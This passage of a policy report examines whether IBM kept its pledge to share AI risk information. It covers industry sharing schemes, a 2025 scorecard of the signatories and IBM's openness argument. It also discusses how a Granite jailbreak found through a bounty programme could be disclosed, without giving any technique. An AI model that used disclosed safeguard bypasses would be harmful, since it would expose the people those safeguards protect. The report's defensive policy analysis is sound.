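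| Open Secure AI Alliance, launched by Nvidia | Inaugural partner, July 2026 | Open security tools and techniques |

The Daybreak partnership is largely commercial. The Next Web's *IBM joins OpenAI’s cyber program to bring frontier AI into enterprise security* reported that its first product is a security service built on OpenAI's models. In Project Glasswing, IBM shares best practices with the other participants and contributes what it finds through coordinated disclosure (IBM, 2026). This normally means telling a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before publishing it.

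Akrites is the closest IBM has come to restricted sharing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are also founding members. A shared response team handles flaws confidentially, works with maintainers on fixes, and takes over maintenance if a critical program has no maintainer. The team uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information. The Linux Foundation also plans to coordinate with government efforts.

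IBM is evidently willing to exchange sensitive information with competitors when someone has set up a system for it. But Akrites covers flaws in ordinary software, many of them found with the help of AI, while the pledge was about risks from AI itself. A security hole in an open-source AI library might count as both, but a jailbreak that works on Granite probably wouldn't fit into Akrites.

A proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance would come much closer to the pledge. Nvidia launched the group with more than 100 partners, including IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. In August 2026 Red Hat, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and other members published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would warn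 anyone affected, look for recurring failures, and use them to advise everyone else. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example of an industry learning from its mistakes.

The Linux Foundation announced the plan almost three years after IBM had promised to work toward sharing risk information. In the announcement, it wrote that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures confidentially.

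SAFE may prove hard to design because it would combine at least information sharing and incident reporting. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum argued that these two and incident response are separate tools, and that confusing them can produce a system too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance was moving under the Linux Foundation, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). If it goes ahead, IBM could use it to report failures in its customers' systems as well as its own. But SAFE would leave existing contracts in force, so client confidentiality could still prevent IBM from reporting many of those incidents.

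## Whether IBM's open publication counts as sharing risk information

IBM has no obvious private channel for warning others about flaws in AI models, but anyone, including other companies and governments, can download its Granite model weights, its catalogue of AI risks and its safety tools. If publishing these counts as sharing risk information, IBM has done a lot to keep its pledge, but there is little sign that it has kept it if only non-public information counts.

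Wang and colleagues took the stricter view in the 2025 scorecard. It is probably the only detailed outside assessment of IBM's record on the commitments, since an earlier one by MIT Technology Review covered only the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

### How the 2025 scorecard works

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the words of the signed text. They scored all 16 signatories on each indicator, 480 decisions in all. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. They started with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.

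Two of the four authors scored every company independently and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the rest to reach a final score. The authors call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. With this much initial disagreement, a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

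The scorecard measures what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. A company gets a zero if too little published evidence was found, whether it acted quietly or did nothing. This is a bigger problem for the information-sharing pledge than for most of the others, because IBM may have had useful contacts with competitors or officials that it never made public.

### IBM's results

| Indicator | IBM | Reason given | Companies that met it |
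|---|---|---|---|
| Shares information with companies | Yes | IBM belongs to the AI Alliance | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | No | No evidence of a lasting arrangement for telling government about Granite | 2 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for safety standards | Yes | IBM belongs to AISIC | 16 of 16 |
| Forum shares information on risks | No | No public evidence that AISIC members exchange sensitive risk information | 7 of 16 |

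IBM therefore scored 50% on the pledge, against an average of 53%. Each of the four indicators counts for 25 percentage points, so 50% was the closest possible score to the average.

To meet the government indicator, companies needed a sustained arrangement for passing on non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had one, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Krishna mentioned IBM's part in the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI. But Wang and colleagues didn't credit Cohere and Stability AI for attending the same meetings, because the companies hadn't initiated them and the contact wasn't ongoing.

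Across all eight commitments, IBM met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%, which was also the average. It came seventh, ahead of every other company outside the Frontier Model Forum. This result slightly overstates IBM's performance, because it received four of its 16 points automatically for marking AI-generated audio and images, which its main models couldn't produce. IBM scored zero on red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

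IBM's best result, apart from the automatic points, was 86% for public reporting, where the average was 64%. But the scorers didn't list IBM among the companies that had discussed their own conduct under the commitments, and had to piece together its record from documents IBM had written for other purposes.

### Whether the AI Alliance point holds up

IBM's point for sharing information with other companies is doubtful. Under the scoring criteria, the information must go beyond what is already public, concern safety risks, model capabilities or ways around safeguards, and be shared mainly to make AI safer. The scorers justify IBM's point only by its membership in the AI Alliance, and they cite only the group's launch announcement. The founders described no exchange of non-public information in that announcement, and the group's known safety work since then is public.

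Wang and colleagues were stricter with other companies. They didn't give Adobe the point for belonging to a coalition that develops technical standards for showing where images and videos come from because, as far as they knew, its members didn't share anything beyond public information. They also refused Inflection the point because its involvement in the Partnership on AI, a founding member of the AI Alliance, didn't appear to include private sharing between companies.

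Stability AI's zero is the hardest to reconcile with IBM's point, because Stability AI was also a founding member of the Alliance. The scorers explain the zero by citing its commercial partnerships, which don't count, and never mention the Alliance. Yet Salesforce got the point for the same reason as IBM. The scorers most likely overlooked Stability AI's membership. They made at least one other error on this indicator, giving Scale AI the point in the summary of results but not in the detailed explanation of its scores.

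IBM's point is also hard to reconcile with its zero for belonging to a forum that shares risk information. If the scorers believed Alliance members were exchanging sensitive findings under agreed restrictions, they could have given IBM both points, as they did for all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Instead, they considered only AISIC when scoring IBM on forum membership.

Without the Alliance point, IBM's overall score would fall only trivially, to 15 out of 30, or 50%, but its score on the pledge would fall to 25%. IBM would keep only the point that every signatory received for belonging to AISIC. Its pledge score would go from about average to well below average, even if Salesforce and Scale AI also lost their doubtful points and the average dropped to 48%.

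One argument for keeping the point is that the scorers were largely giving Frontier Model Forum members credit for membership too, since those members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the scorecard's cut-off. But when the Forum announced the agreement, it reported that it had already helped to alert researchers at member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's threat reports. Membership in the Forum was therefore better evidence of sharing than membership in the Alliance.

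A second reason is that the pledge only required companies to "work toward" sharing, and Wang and colleagues chose to reward "constructive steps" where the White House had been vague. The Alliance's safety engineers presumably tell each other some things they haven't published, which is decent evidence that IBM made an effort. But this kind of sharing doesn't meet the scorecard's criteria, so IBM should lose the point under them.

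### IBM's argument for openness

IBM has argued in general terms that openness makes AI safer, but it doesn't appear to have claimed that publishing openly fulfils the pledge. In his October 2023 statement, a month after IBM signed the commitments, Krishna wrote that "the best way to address potential AI safety concerns is through open innovation". He expected safety science to advance faster if a wide range of developers and academics worked on it in the open.

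IBM argued more specifically in its February 2025 safety framework that open models attract more scrutiny, "increasing the likelihood that vulnerabilities are identified and patched".

This is a good argument for publishing models and tools. A university or start-up that no industry forum would invite can test Granite without asking IBM's permission and tell IBM what it found. In explaining Stability AI's scores, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that releasing model weights and documenting the training data helps others do safety research, although they gave the company no point for it.

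IBM's open publication could also count under the wording of the pledge. The White House never specified that the information had to be non-public; that requirement is the scorers' interpretation. A company that publishes a description of a new risk has, in a literal sense, shared it with companies and governments.

Meta has made much the same argument, claiming that it kept the information-sharing pledge by publicly releasing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited that material under public reporting but did not count it as information sharing. They also did not count Salesforce's 20 or more public articles as sharing information with government.

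The scorers' argument is stronger. Public reporting is a separate commitment, and if a company could satisfy both by publishing, the information-sharing pledge would add very little. IBM's 86% already includes credit for its openness.

A more serious problem for IBM's argument is that some of the information the pledge covers is dangerous to publish. The White House evidently recognised this, because it asked companies in the public-reporting commitment to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A published jailbreak helps attackers for as long as it works. If a company publishes what it knows about a group trying to steal its models, the group knows to change its methods. Even a safety test can be hazardous if it contains detailed questions about making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing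 of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes plans to share some safety resources that are "too sensitive to release publicly".

IBM already accepts secrecy for flaws in ordinary software. In July 2026, it launched a commercial version of Lightwell, a service for fixing flaws in open-source code (IBM, 2026). One part of the service, initially available to a limited number of customers, acts as an intermediary for "secured patch embargoes", in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. By October, IBM and Red Hat had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to IBM (2026).

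All of that code is open, but IBM still doesn't think everyone should hear about every flaw immediately. IBM could take the same approach with Granite by continuing to publish the weights while telling only a limited group about a jailbreak it hasn't yet fixed. Krishna (2026), in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, called it essential to secure both AI and open-source software, but IBM doesn't appear to have set up an embargo system for flaws in AI models.

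### Who would hear about a new jailbreak

Suppose a researcher discovers a way of wording requests that gets around Granite's safeguards, and tells IBM. Suppose also that this jailbreak may work on other companies' models. If it worked only on Granite, it would be less alarming, because Granite is much less capable than the leading models.

IBM has invited researchers to look for this kind of flaw. The scorers found no IBM bounty programme at the end of 2024, but IBM has since announced one with HackerOne, a security company that connects businesses with outside researchers. IBM is offering up to $100,000 in total to invited researchers who jailbreak Granite while Granite Guardian is running. IBM reports that the attacks in HarmBench, a standard test, succeed only 0.03% of the time against that combination, so a successful attack is likely to be new.

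IBM's researchers plan to use successful attacks to generate training data that will make Granite more resistant. IBM also expects the programme to help the open-source community understand security problems better. But the announcement doesn't include a procedure for warning other developers or a government. If IBM fixed Granite and did nothing else, other developers would still be exposed.

| What IBM could do | Who would learn of the jailbreak | When | Main drawback |
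|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it openly | Everyone, including attackers | Immediately, or later if IBM waits for a fix | Attackers can try it on every model |
| Share it with a restricted group | The group's members | Before publication, while they can still prepare | Developers outside the group hear nothing |
| Report it to government | The agency that receives the report | After IBM has confirmed the problem | Other developers hear only if the agency tells them |

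Publishing the jailbreak immediately would be fairest to small developers, who would learn of it at the same time as OpenAI or Google. It would also let attackers use the jailbreak while IBM retrained Granite or updated Guardian, and until users installed the new version. Waiting for a fix would protect Granite's users better, but other companies would remain unaware in the meantime and might have no fix of their own when IBM published.

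Restricted sharing addresses that problem by giving other developers time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also limits what they can do with the information, so a competitor couldn't use IBM's report just to build a better product. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as strengthening safeguards and checking a company's own systems for the same weakness.

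IBM isn't among the companies taking part. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers, so IBM could wait some time.

Another weakness of restricted sharing is specific to open models. IBM can't know everyone who has downloaded Granite, so it can't warn them all privately about a flaw. It would eventually have to publish at least enough to persuade them to update. IBM's case for openness is strongest here, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can often fix a flaw without telling anyone.

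The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" for formal, one-way notices to a government authority about events that cross a defined threshold, usually because a law requires them. A company can also voluntarily brief officials about a new capability or an early red-teaming result, which the Forum counts as information sharing. The pledge is much closer to information sharing. A jailbreak that a researcher found in testing, and that harmed nobody, probably wouldn't cross the threshold for a formal report, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for such near misses.

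It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators, and that an agency able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them. The Forum has an interest in saying this, since its members would have to do the reporting. But the first warning is plausible, because IBM would probably hesitate to tell a competitor about a failure at a client bank if that could start an investigation.

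For a serious jailbreak, IBM would do best to share the information privately before publishing it. It could warn the developers whose models were likely to be vulnerable, and brief the government if the jailbreak exposed a dangerous capability. Once the developers had fixes, IBM could publish what Granite's users and smaller developers needed to know. IBM is well prepared to publish but would have to improvise the private warnings.
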